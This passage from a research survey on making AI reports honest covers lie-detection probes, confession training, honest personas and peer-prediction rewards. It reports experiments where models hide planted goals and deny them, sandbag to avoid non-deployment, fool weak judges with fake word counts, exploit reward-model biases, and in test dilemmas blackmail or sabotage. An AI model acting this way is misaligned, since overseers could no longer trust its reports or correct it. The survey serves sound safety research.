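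For comparison, the researchers told or pressured ordinary models to lie about trivia that the models had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The table gives median *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed honesty and deception | 0.85 | 0.52 |
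| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that reads replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the model's reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Part of this lead comes from how the cases were selected, because the experimenters had discarded every case in which the reasoning did not reveal the model's belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that no such experiment can fully avoid circularity, because proving that a model believes what it denies is already a form of lie detection. The test therefore cannot include lies that leave no trace in any setting.

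In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts, all containing falsehoods that a reader could recognise from the transcript, for instance because the assistant misreported what a tool had returned. They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could detect from the transcript, so the experiment tests transfer from checkable falsehoods to ones that only the experimenters can identify.

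The experimenters accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The transcript may clearly establish it, the model may say it once they remove a pressure to say otherwise, or the model may have done well on training data that it could fit only by learning the fact. In one test of the second kind, a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question in all ten runs, then a hint led it to give a different one. The most flexible probe was nearly perfect at detecting the switch in all but the smallest models.

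Another test used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe had to distinguish a model's false denials of having a goal from its true ones. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid an assumption about gender, and 0.63 for the one trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics.

A much simpler method did as well as the probe. The experimenters asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 with this method and 0.908 with the probe. For these models, the probe therefore added little to what the output probabilities already showed. This result is also relevant to attempts to train models to confess.

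Hollinsworth and colleagues investigated the failure on the mathematics model and argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal when questioned. AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but it shows how hard these probes are to refute. If a low score can mean either that the probe failed or that the model lacked the belief, experimenters need other evidence of whether the model held the belief.

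The eighth model promoted a fictional company to users on an enterprise plan and behaved normally towards users on a free plan. It denied this goal to both. The probe separated false denials from true ones almost perfectly on the enterprise plan, but it caught only 2 per cent of the same false denials on the free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users might be said to believe its denial. If so, the probe reads the beliefs of whichever character is active, much as the earlier probes read Alice's. An auditor who questioned the model only on the free plan would then get a sincere denial of a goal that the model pursues on the enterprise plan.

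*Activation oracles* replace the probe with a language model. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a variety of tasks to explain their own activations in ordinary language. The oracles handled unfamiliar settings and did at least as well as the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. Researchers can usually score such tests because they trained the hidden behaviour into the model themselves. A good score therefore shows that an oracle can recover behaviour that was put there deliberately, but it doesn't establish what the model believes about matters its makers don't know.

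An oracle also closely resembles the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined in 2021. In unfamiliar cases, it could either describe what the activations represent or give the explanation that its trainers would have found most convincing. An oracle is capable enough to simulate an opinion itself, whereas a linear probe can repeat a simulated opinion only if the model has already computed it.

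### When is a decodable signal a belief?

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

A probe can be accurate without having found what the model believes. For any claim, a language model might represent whether it appears as fact in encyclopaedias, whether experts accept it and whether most readers would agree. On questions with well-known answers, all three usually match the truth, so a probe that decodes any of them will pass the test, even if the model itself doesn't rely on it. Similarly, the SmartVault's predictor may need to represent what the robber and a guard think. If the guard is right in every training case, a probe that decodes the guard's beliefs will look accurate in training but will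 be wrong when the guard is wrong.

One reply, from Collin Burns in 2022, is that a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Even with a short list, distinguishing the model's belief from the opinion of the best-informed humans would require questions on which the two differ and for which the experimenter knows which answer is the model's and which is the humans'.

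Farquhar and colleagues also think that the word "belief" matters less than the argument suggests. They want to find whatever in the model's weights makes its predictions succeed. A probe should therefore identify a signal that the model uses, and researchers can test this by altering the signal and watching what else changes. If they switched the predictor's representation of the diamond from "present" to "stolen", its forecasts of what a guard will find in the vault should change too.

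In a simple test of this kind, Mallen and colleagues altered a model's activations. Changes along the line between the average activations for true and false statements affected its answers far more than changes along the directions that ordinary classifiers had found. Two probes can therefore be similarly accurate even though only one reads something that strongly affects the model's output. But a simulated opinion can also influence a model's answers, so this test can't identify a belief unless it also covers predictions or actions that depend on the facts rather than on what somebody thinks.

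A more practical reply is that some uses of detectors don't require beliefs. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that detectors will be one useful tool among several for catching misbehaviour, from a "strong hope", that they will support claims such as a 95 per cent probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A detector that only responds to something correlated with lying could fulfil the weak hope, which Cooney and colleagues consider plausible. They consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods. The better results from October narrow the gap for some models, but determining whether a reporter honestly answers a question that nobody can check would still require fulfilling something close to the strong hope.

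### What a successful probe says about the reporter

Suppose a probe has proved accurate on resolvable questions, and developers use it to check a trained reporter on the 100 later SmartVault cases, 20 of which involve tampering the evaluator would miss. If the reporter is a simulator and the probe reads the truth, they disagree in those 20 cases. Developers can see the disagreement and investigate even if they cannot label those cases. The quirky models are good evidence that such disagreements can expose a false answer.

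If the probe and the reporter agree in all 100 cases, either both follow the truth or both follow the evaluator. A probe trained on the same labels as the reporter is especially likely to make the same errors. Agreement is stronger evidence of truth when the probe had different training data, or when it has previously been right when it disagreed with the evaluator.

The quirky models gave false answers even though probes read the correct ones from their activations, so an accurate probe does not make the reporter honest. The probe does show that the correct answer was available inside the model, which is one of the conditions for a discriminating test of honesty. If the reporter still gives the evaluator's answer, ignorance cannot be the reason, and the fault must lie in what training taught it to report.

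## Do models trained to admit misconduct also admit what nobody can check?

A probe may catch a model that knows the right answer and reports something else, but developers would rather have a model that admits the truth when asked. Some of the most important questions are about the model's own conduct, such as whether it took a shortcut or is pursuing a goal its user doesn't know about. There may be no way to check the answers in ordinary use, but researchers can check them in an experiment by giving the model a secret. They train the model to be honest about something else, ask it about the secret, and compare its answer with what they planted.

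The weakness of this design is that a planted secret may differ from one that arises in ordinary training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) warn in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that planted behaviour can be confined to a narrow part of the model and easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method under test. *Spilling the Beans* points out that ordinary training might also teach a model to pursue a goal it cannot put into words. Even an honest model could not report such a goal.

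### From factual errors to hidden goals

For *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. Each of 385 high-school questions appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. The training covered the false answers as well as the admissions, so the model learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

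The test was very different. The model carried out tasks of 20 to 150 turns, and its system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start) gave it a hidden goal and told it to keep the goal confidential. In one task it was to book visitors only on American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. In another it was to share the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards the researchers asked whether it had a hidden goal, and scored its replies with

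F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of its admissions that were true and recall is the share of hidden goals it admitted. Before the training, the model never admitted one and scored 0. Afterwards it scored 0.98. A model that confessed every time would score only 0.67 if half of the cases contained a hidden goal, and the trained model made false admissions in no more than 1 per cent of cases without one.

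The trained model also revealed 28 to 100 per cent of the details of its goals, depending on the task, compared with none before training. When the researchers gave it an innocent goal to cite as a decoy, this share stayed the same in three of the four tasks.

Training the model to give the false answers was essential. When the researchers trained only the admissions and supplied the false answers as context, detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any task. They suggest that learning to give false answers makes the model less truthful on the training questions, so learning to admit them requires a larger change, which then generalizes further.

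Some of the confessions may reflect disobedience rather than honesty. The model had to disobey its system prompt to confess, and the training made it less obedient in general. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the model followed the system prompt 61 per cent of the time, down from 72. The researchers think this probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause.

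The test also did not require the model to know anything about itself, because the hidden goal was written in the prompt. When the researchers questioned the trained model about transcripts from the original GPT-4.1, it was only slightly worse at detecting hidden goals, although it revealed fewer details.

### Rewarding the confession separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a report. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including implicit ones, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores only the report, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that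 cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating, and can get more by admitting it.

On tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of misconduct that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9 per cent if the model misbehaved half the time, and 44 per cent if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to confess to genuine confusion, for example when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

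The judge is not told whether the model complied, so it can only reward a confession for being convincing, and an evaluation simulator would also produce convincing confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is still the easiest way to earn the reward. In their example, a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests, so it earns more by cheating. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that has cheated can show exactly how it did so, and if the judge accepts this evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more than a false one.

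An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports the argument. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and its true accuracy fell. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

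This is encouraging, but a judge can easily confirm a miscounted sentence once somebody points it out. The incentive can favor silence if misconduct is hard to notice and hard to explain. Suppose an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If the model leaves out some subtle tampering, the judge notices one time in 100. If it discloses the tampering, the judge misunderstands the explanation and rejects it five times in 100. Silence then earns 0.99 on average and disclosure earns 0.95. A penalty of more than 4 for each omission the judge notices would make disclosure the better choice. As with audits of forecasters, though, no penalty is large enough if the judge never notices the omission.

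In Barak and colleagues' experiments, confessions generally improved with training but seemed to get worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The model had information that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't mention doing so to stay below the limit. This may illustrate the difficulty of judging confessions, because a judge can check that an answer is wrong much more easily than why the model gave it.

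The report is also limited by the questions it covers. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out something that nobody thought to ask about. The missing information might appear in the model's written reasoning, but that is becoming a less dependable source. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Confessions have an advantage here because they still worked in OpenAI's tests when the model gave its original answer without written reasoning.

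### An honest persona

If someone who saw only a model's answers could have written the training confessions, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to simulate that person. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) designed the training data in *Split Personality Training* to avoid this. They had models perform tasks under two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged a particular fault, for example by telling the model not to upset a user whose essay it was reviewing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed each answer with access to both prompts and both answers, so it had information about the model's behaviour that an ordinary reader could not have. This produced 28,321 examples from six models, on 11 topics such as flattery, overconfidence and invented statistics.

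These reviews come from a second, "honest" persona, trained as a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The main model answers with the weights off, so the persona cannot affect the answer. The developers then switch the weights on, and the persona reviews the answer using the model's internal states. Each review ends with "pass" or "fail".

Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward model and to deny doing so. For instance, the reward model supposedly gave higher scores to answers that mention countries' populations. Half of the test answers exploited such a bias.

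| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The compromised model, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama, without persona training | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Persona trained on all 11 topics | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Persona trained without topics related to reward hacking | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The last row is good evidence of transfer between kinds of misconduct. The comparison with ordinary Llama is harder to interpret, because that model had neither knowledge of the biases nor training as a reviewer. Training ordinary Llama the same way would show how much of the improvement came from learning to be a more suspicious reader. The researchers also trained each version only once, and reported the best result from two to four wordings of the request for a review.

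The persona's written reviews are more convincing evidence than its scores. It often explained which invented bias the model had exploited, and in many cases named a fictitious Oxford study from its training. When the researchers switched it on in an empty conversation and asked it about itself, it often listed biases it had learned. A reader who knew only the answers could not have known this. In many other cases, the persona described an exploit accurately but argued that it was legitimate and passed the answer, so the final verdict can understate how much the persona discloses.

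In separate tests on smaller models, the persona also generalised well to most topics left out of its training. The exception was invented statistics, which it detected very poorly unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may have an internal record that it is flattering a user, but none that a number is made up.

### Secrets that the researchers did not plant

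Casademunt and colleagues studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, so the researchers did not need to plant secrets in them. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false claims about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have at least some of the suppressed knowledge. The researchers selected 90 test questions on which a Qwen3 model was especially inaccurate and compiled more than 1,500 correct facts from an uncensored model's answers.

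They then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Over ten attempts at each question, the share of the facts that the smaller model got right rose from 26 to 73 per cent. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them before the fine-tuning.

Training on ordinary chat data without an emphasis on honesty also made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty data did. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations helped too. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some successful methods work by impairing a model's ability to hide information. But further training does not always do this. The models became less honest when trained on the same chat questions with answers written by DeepSeek, another Chinese model.

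When asked to confess without any special training, the larger model usually admitted its false responses, but it also confessed to some true ones. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. Yet when the researchers presented the same responses as another model's work, the censored models judged them almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. The smaller model could evidently recognise falsehoods that it had not admitted to.

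These secrets are more natural than planted ones, but they are still unlike a fact that only the AI knows, because the developers trained the censorship deliberately and the suppressed facts are widely known outside China. The researchers also favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones that they always refused, so the test under-represents facts that the models consistently withhold. Even so, no method eliminated false responses.

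### Honesty, a cue or a judge's approval?

A model might confess because it has acquired a general habit of honesty. It might instead have learned to treat certain questions as a cue that the questioner wants an admission. Or it might be predicting what a judge would mark as a good confession. All three lead to the same confession when somebody asks a guilty model directly about an offence that the judge can recognise. In other cases they lead to different behaviour:

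| Case | Confesses from honesty? | Confesses on cue? | Confesses to satisfy the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, but looks guilty to the judge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guilty, but looks innocent to the judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guilty and looks it, but the question lacks the cue | Yes | No | Yes |

The low rate of false admissions in *Spilling the Beans* is evidence that models don't simply confess whenever they are accused. But the innocent cases in that experiment were ordinary tasks without a hidden goal. A stricter test would include innocent conduct that looks suspicious, such as a booking agent that has a good reason to always choose the same airline.

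The trained model also did better than the original on questions it had not trained on, about whether it had been fully transparent or had followed OpenAI's rules for its behaviour. Questions about harm worked less well, partly because some of the hidden goals were not obviously harmful. The cue would therefore have to be quite broad, but it could still be something like "an interrogation has begun".

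The weak-judge experiment does not show whether the model was being honest or seeking the judge's approval, since the judge could verify the honest confessions. *Split Personality Training* comes closer to the case in the table's second row. Its biases are invented, so an outsider cannot recognise them as exploits from the answer alone. But its training did not reward the model for satisfying a judge that had no information about them. To test this directly, researchers could reward confessions using a judge with a permanent blind spot, then ask the model about misconduct within that blind spot that it knows about and the researchers can verify.

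Two further controls are useful. One is to give another copy of the model the same amount of ordinary training, because the censored models became more truthful even without honesty training. The other is to ask the trained model about a transcript from a different model. If it does as well as it does on its own transcripts, it may only be reading the transcript. Barak and colleagues had not yet run this comparison for confessions but said they hoped to.

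### How far alignment training carries

Confession training is one case of the wider problem of training good behaviour that extends to situations the training doesn't cover. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, also at Anthropic, report both narrow and far-reaching changes, and their experiments suggest what determines how far a change extends.

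Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. At first it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and more of this data reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases so close to the test did not produce a matching improvement in a broader automated audit.

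Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave careful advice in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The model improved as much on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it did best of all the models they compared on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial to this improvement. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

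The two accounts are consistent. Training on examples of the right action often has narrow effects, as Lindsey writes and as the first attempt by Kutasov and colleagues illustrates. Varied training that explains why an action is right can affect behavior in a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and confessions are meant to expose that kind of cheating.

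They also found that after training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn to describe the character its developers want without fully adopting that character's beliefs. If it gave that description when asked about its own aims, the answer would be wrong but very convincing.

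Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report transfer for a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced these failures on a benchmark not used in development, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. However, they chose failures that benchmarks can measure, and they give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. Their results show that improvements can carry over from one measurable test to another, which is a smaller step than going from a planted secret to one nobody knows about.

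Developers could try to apply the lesson of the advice experiment to confessions by teaching a model why it should be honest across many subjects, instead of training it repeatedly on planted secrets. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on test-like cases makes misconduct harder to detect without greatly reducing it elsewhere. A model trained on planted secrets could likewise learn to confess those and keep hiding others, and tests built on planted secrets would no longer detect that it was hiding anything.

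## Can training reward truth on questions that never resolve?

The methods described so far train or test honesty on questions that somebody can check, and rely on generalization for the rest. Some researchers have tried to change the training objective so that it also covers questions nobody can check. One approach is to score each report against other reports. Another, called Scientist AI, is to treat what people say as evidence and train a predictor to infer what is true from it.

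### Paying reporters to predict each other

Suppose two reporters judge whether a camera's picture is genuine, and nobody will ever find out whether it is. The picture is equally likely to be genuine or fake. Each reporter has a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so they agree 68 per cent of the time. Each reporter's answer is therefore evidence about the other's.

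*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, turns this evidence into a reward. With the logarithmic rule, a reporter's score can be written as

log₂ P(peer's answer | reporter's answer) − log₂ P(peer's answer).

In the example, the first probability is 0.68 if the reporters agree and 0.32 if they don't, and the second is always 0.5. A reporter scores 0.44 bits for agreement and −0.64 for disagreement, so honest reporters average 0.096 bits. A reporter who says the opposite of what she saw, while her peer stays honest, averages −0.30 bits. Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning no reporter can gain by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs.

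Rewarding reporters only for agreeing wouldn't have this effect. Suppose tampering occurs in only 10 per cent of cases, and signals are still 80 per cent accurate. If a reporter sees signs of tampering, the probability that her peer sees them too is only 0.38, so she is more likely to agree with her peer if she says that the camera is fine. The logarithmic score compares each answer with how common it usually is. Under that score, she averages 0.054 bits for honestly reporting tampering and −0.051 bits for falsely saying "fine".

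### When everyone repeats the same opinion

Suppose both reporters also know what an evaluator thinks, and she says "yes" to half of the questions. If they both repeat her opinion, they always agree, and their score is the same whether or not she is right. A scorer who estimates the probabilities from their reports finds that one answer predicts the other with certainty, and gives them log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, more than ten times what honest reporters score. If the scorer keeps using the probabilities for honest reporters, the pair still scores 0.44 bits on every question.

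Repeating the evaluator is also an equilibrium, because if one reporter does it, the other would lower her score by reporting her private signal instead. Peer prediction can therefore give two evaluation simulators higher scores than two honest reporters, even though it leaves an honest reporter no reason to lie when her peer is also honest.

Copies of one language model can agree without imitating an evaluator, because they learned from the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. If two copies always make the same mistakes and say "yes" half the time, they earn the full bit of reward no matter how inaccurate they are.

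### The Bayesian truth serum

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), Dražen Prelec asked respondents for two things: their own answer and a prediction of how many people would give each answer. Suppose a share x̄ₖ of respondents choose answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. Someone who chooses k and predicts the shares yⱼ receives

log₂(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log₂(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

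The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term, weighted by a positive α, scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule, which reaches its maximum of zero when the prediction is exactly right.

The first term can reward a respondent for reporting something she thinks is probably false. In the example with 10 per cent tampering, a respondent who sees signs of tampering thinks there is only a 31 per cent chance that it happened. If it did, 80 per cent of respondents will report tampering, against an average prediction of 34 per cent, and each of them earns 1.22 bits. If it didn't, 20 per cent will report it, against an average prediction of 24 per cent, and each of them loses 0.28 bits. Reporting tampering therefore earns her 0.18 bits on average, while saying that the camera is fine loses her 0.45. The serum is designed to elicit her signal, so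 the scorer still has to work out what the signals imply.

The truth result assumes that respondents share a prior and know how signals depend on the facts. It also requires an infinite number of respondents, as Gao and colleagues point out, but later versions of the serum work with as few as three.

The serum handles a shared opinion better than the pairwise score does. If everyone repeats an opinion that everyone knows, they also predict the result correctly, so both terms are zero. But a lone honest respondent who contradicts them is penalized heavily, because almost nobody else gives that answer. Respondents may also know the evaluator's opinion only roughly. Suppose each guesses it correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors. Reporting these guesses scores an average of 0.21 bits on the first term, compared with 0.18 for honest reports on a yes-or-no question whose two answers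 are equally likely beforehand, when respondents' signals are 80 per cent accurate.

### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues use better-informed forecasters as a substitute for the outcome. In their self-resolving market, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability. The last forecast then becomes the reference r, and a forecaster who changed the market's probabilities from q′ to q receives

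Σᵢ rᵢ log₂(qᵢ / q′ᵢ).

A forecaster who raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.58 bits if the market closes at 0.95 and loses 1.12 bits if it closes at 0.1. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because too few people forecast after them for the final forecast to be a fair test of theirs.

A forecaster who was scored against the very next person could gain by misleading that person, since two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two hesitant ones. Each independent signal that arrives later weakens her influence. Srinivasan and colleagues bound the gap between her own belief and what she expects the last forecaster to believe, even if she lies. With k later signals that she cannot see, the gap is at most

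¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)ᵏ.

Here η is the smallest probability of any signal given the fact, and δ measures how differently the signals are distributed when the answer is "yes" and when it is "no". For signals that are 80 per cent accurate, both are 0.2, and the bound is about 0.94 × 0.8ᵏ. The bound falls below 0.01 once there are 21 later signals. A second theorem implies that, if the last forecaster is honest, nine later signals are enough to make honesty strictly the best policy in this example.

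The proof assumes that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, share a prior, and know all this about each other. Each signal must lead to a different belief, so that others can infer the signal from the forecast. Signals must also be independent given the true answer, as in the standard theory of ordinary prediction markets. The only unusual assumption is that no signal is extremely weak or strong.

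Srinivasan and colleagues state that forecasters earn nothing in their market if they ignore their signals and all make the same report. Forecasters who repeat an evaluator's opinion can still earn a reward, because their reports vary from question to question. The first to move the market from 0.5 to near certainty in the evaluator's opinion earns almost 1 bit. Later forecasters who repeat the opinion earn nothing, but any who move the market back towards their own signals lose. The assumption of independent signals excludes this case, in which every forecaster makes the evaluator's mistakes.

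*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classifies the design as a sequential form of peer prediction, and is more sceptical of ordinary markets that pay out at their own final price. It calls such a price a bubble with no fundamental value behind it. One market on scientific replications paid out this way after the replications took too long. Its prices had correctly predicted 75 per cent of the replication results, but this is weak evidence about self-resolving markets because the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments.

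### Why spot checks can do better

Gao and colleagues prove that the problem of shared opinions affects all mechanisms that use only the participants' reports and require no advance knowledge of how signals are distributed. Such a mechanism can't detect which signal the reports are based on. Students who grade essays, for example, could all base their grades on length, which takes no effort to see. For every such mechanism, there are situations in which all the graders would earn more by coordinating on length than by reading the essays. In some experiments, people reported truthfully, but in one they colluded on uninformative answers.

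Checking some of the reports against a trusted answer helps, and Gao and colleagues show that it works better without peer prediction. In the example of the two reporters, suppose the evaluator's opinion is unrelated to the truth and a check uses the same logarithmic score, with the truth in place of the peer's answer. An honest reporter earns 0.28 bits per check on average, and one who repeats the evaluator earns nothing. If peer prediction decides the payment whenever there is no check, honesty pays the pair better only if

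0.28p + 0.096(1 − p) > 1 × (1 − p),

which requires checking more than 76 per cent of the reports. If unchecked reports earn a flat fee, any positive chance of a check makes honesty the better choice, as with random audits, as long as forming an honest opinion takes no effort. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this comparison that allows for effort, and find that it applies to every peer-prediction mechanism they know of that works without prior knowledge of the signals.

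Their alternative has the same limits as random audits. It doesn't help with questions that never resolve, and an evaluation simulator whose evaluator makes mistakes only on those questions will pass every spot check.

### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) applied the logarithmic peer score to language models. Several models answer a question at length, and another model, called the expert, supplies the probabilities used in the score. An answer scores well if reading it helps the expert predict the other models' answers. The expert can be very weak, because it predicts text and doesn't judge whether an answer is right.

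Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of them told to deceive, and scored the answers with an expert of only 135 million parameters. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

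This is a success for training without labels, but three of the four copies were answering honestly. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver among four participants scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored better when two of the four deceived, and results were mixed when three did. With that expert, a participant also generally scored higher by answering honestly than by deceiving, however many of the others deceived.

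Smaller experts often did better in other tests too. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer by itself, so it relies more heavily on the answer it has just read, and a misleading one does more damage to its predictions. But the advantage of weak experts is also a warning about the reward. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct:

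| Size of expert or judge, in parameters | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no fact tend to be low, so their signs matter more than their sizes. For the two largest experts the correlation was negative, meaning that better scores went with worse answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best one. A developer who does this is again assuming that what works on checkable questions will work on uncheckable ones.

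The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suggest that models' prior beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics. Another possible explanation is that models share popular misconceptions in those subjects, which would make their wrong answers good predictors of each other.

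The theory behind the method doesn't cover shared misconceptions. One theorem states that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. In its model, though, each participant has a single private answer, can only report or distort it, and doesn't also know an evaluator's opinion. A second theorem allows participants to have different priors, but its guarantee needs a large group. For a multiple-choice question with four options, about 1,500 participants and as many experts are needed for the guarantee to hold with 95 per cent probability, if the two constants that measure how much beliefs vary are both 1 and each participant may gain at most 0.1 by lying. The training experiment had four participants and one expert. The theorem gives a sufficient number, so a smaller group might be enough, but its proof can't explain the experimental results.

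Qiu and colleagues checked whether the method only rewards similarity to the majority. They used models from different families, equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback. Weak experts still did well. These are useful controls against deception by some participants, but the experiments do not test for evaluation simulation. Such a test would give every participant the same plausible false opinion and see whether anyone who contradicts it earns more.

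### Treating statements as evidence

Suppose one source says a compound is toxic and a second copies the claim. Peer prediction would reward the copy. A scientist would ask why each source made the claim, and would learn nothing more about the compound from the second. Bengio and colleagues (July 2026) propose a training method based on this reasoning. Their Scientist AI Predictor takes a context x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), a probability that y is true.

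Before training, a program would sort all the source material into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, computed results and proved statements would become factual records. Nearly everything else would become a *communication act*, which records only that a named source said something at a certain place and time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. A record that the website stated this would be true even though the statement itself is false.

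An evaluator's mistake therefore does much less harm than in ordinary training. If she wrongly calls the SmartVault's diamond safe, the record is that she called it safe, which is true. The predictor can learn to forecast her mistakes perfectly without having to assert them. In the impossibility theorems, learnable mistakes guarantee a simulator because the AI is rewarded for agreeing with them. Here, her mistakes are just facts about her, as long as the sorting program never records her opinion as a measurement.

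The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable. When the predictor has to account for A saying X, a component called the Explainer proposes possible causes, which must include "X is true". Other causes might be that A misread an instrument or has something to sell. The predictor assigns each cause a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities to better account for the records. Without the requirement to include "X is true", the predictor might learn a great deal about what people say without having to estimate whether it is true.

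A calculation shows the intended effect. Suppose X starts with a probability of 0.5, and a source says X 90 per cent of the time when X is true and 30 per cent of the time when X is false. After the source says X, the probability of X rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If a second, equally reliable source also says X, and its errors are independent of the first's, the probability rises to 0.9. If the second source only repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.75.

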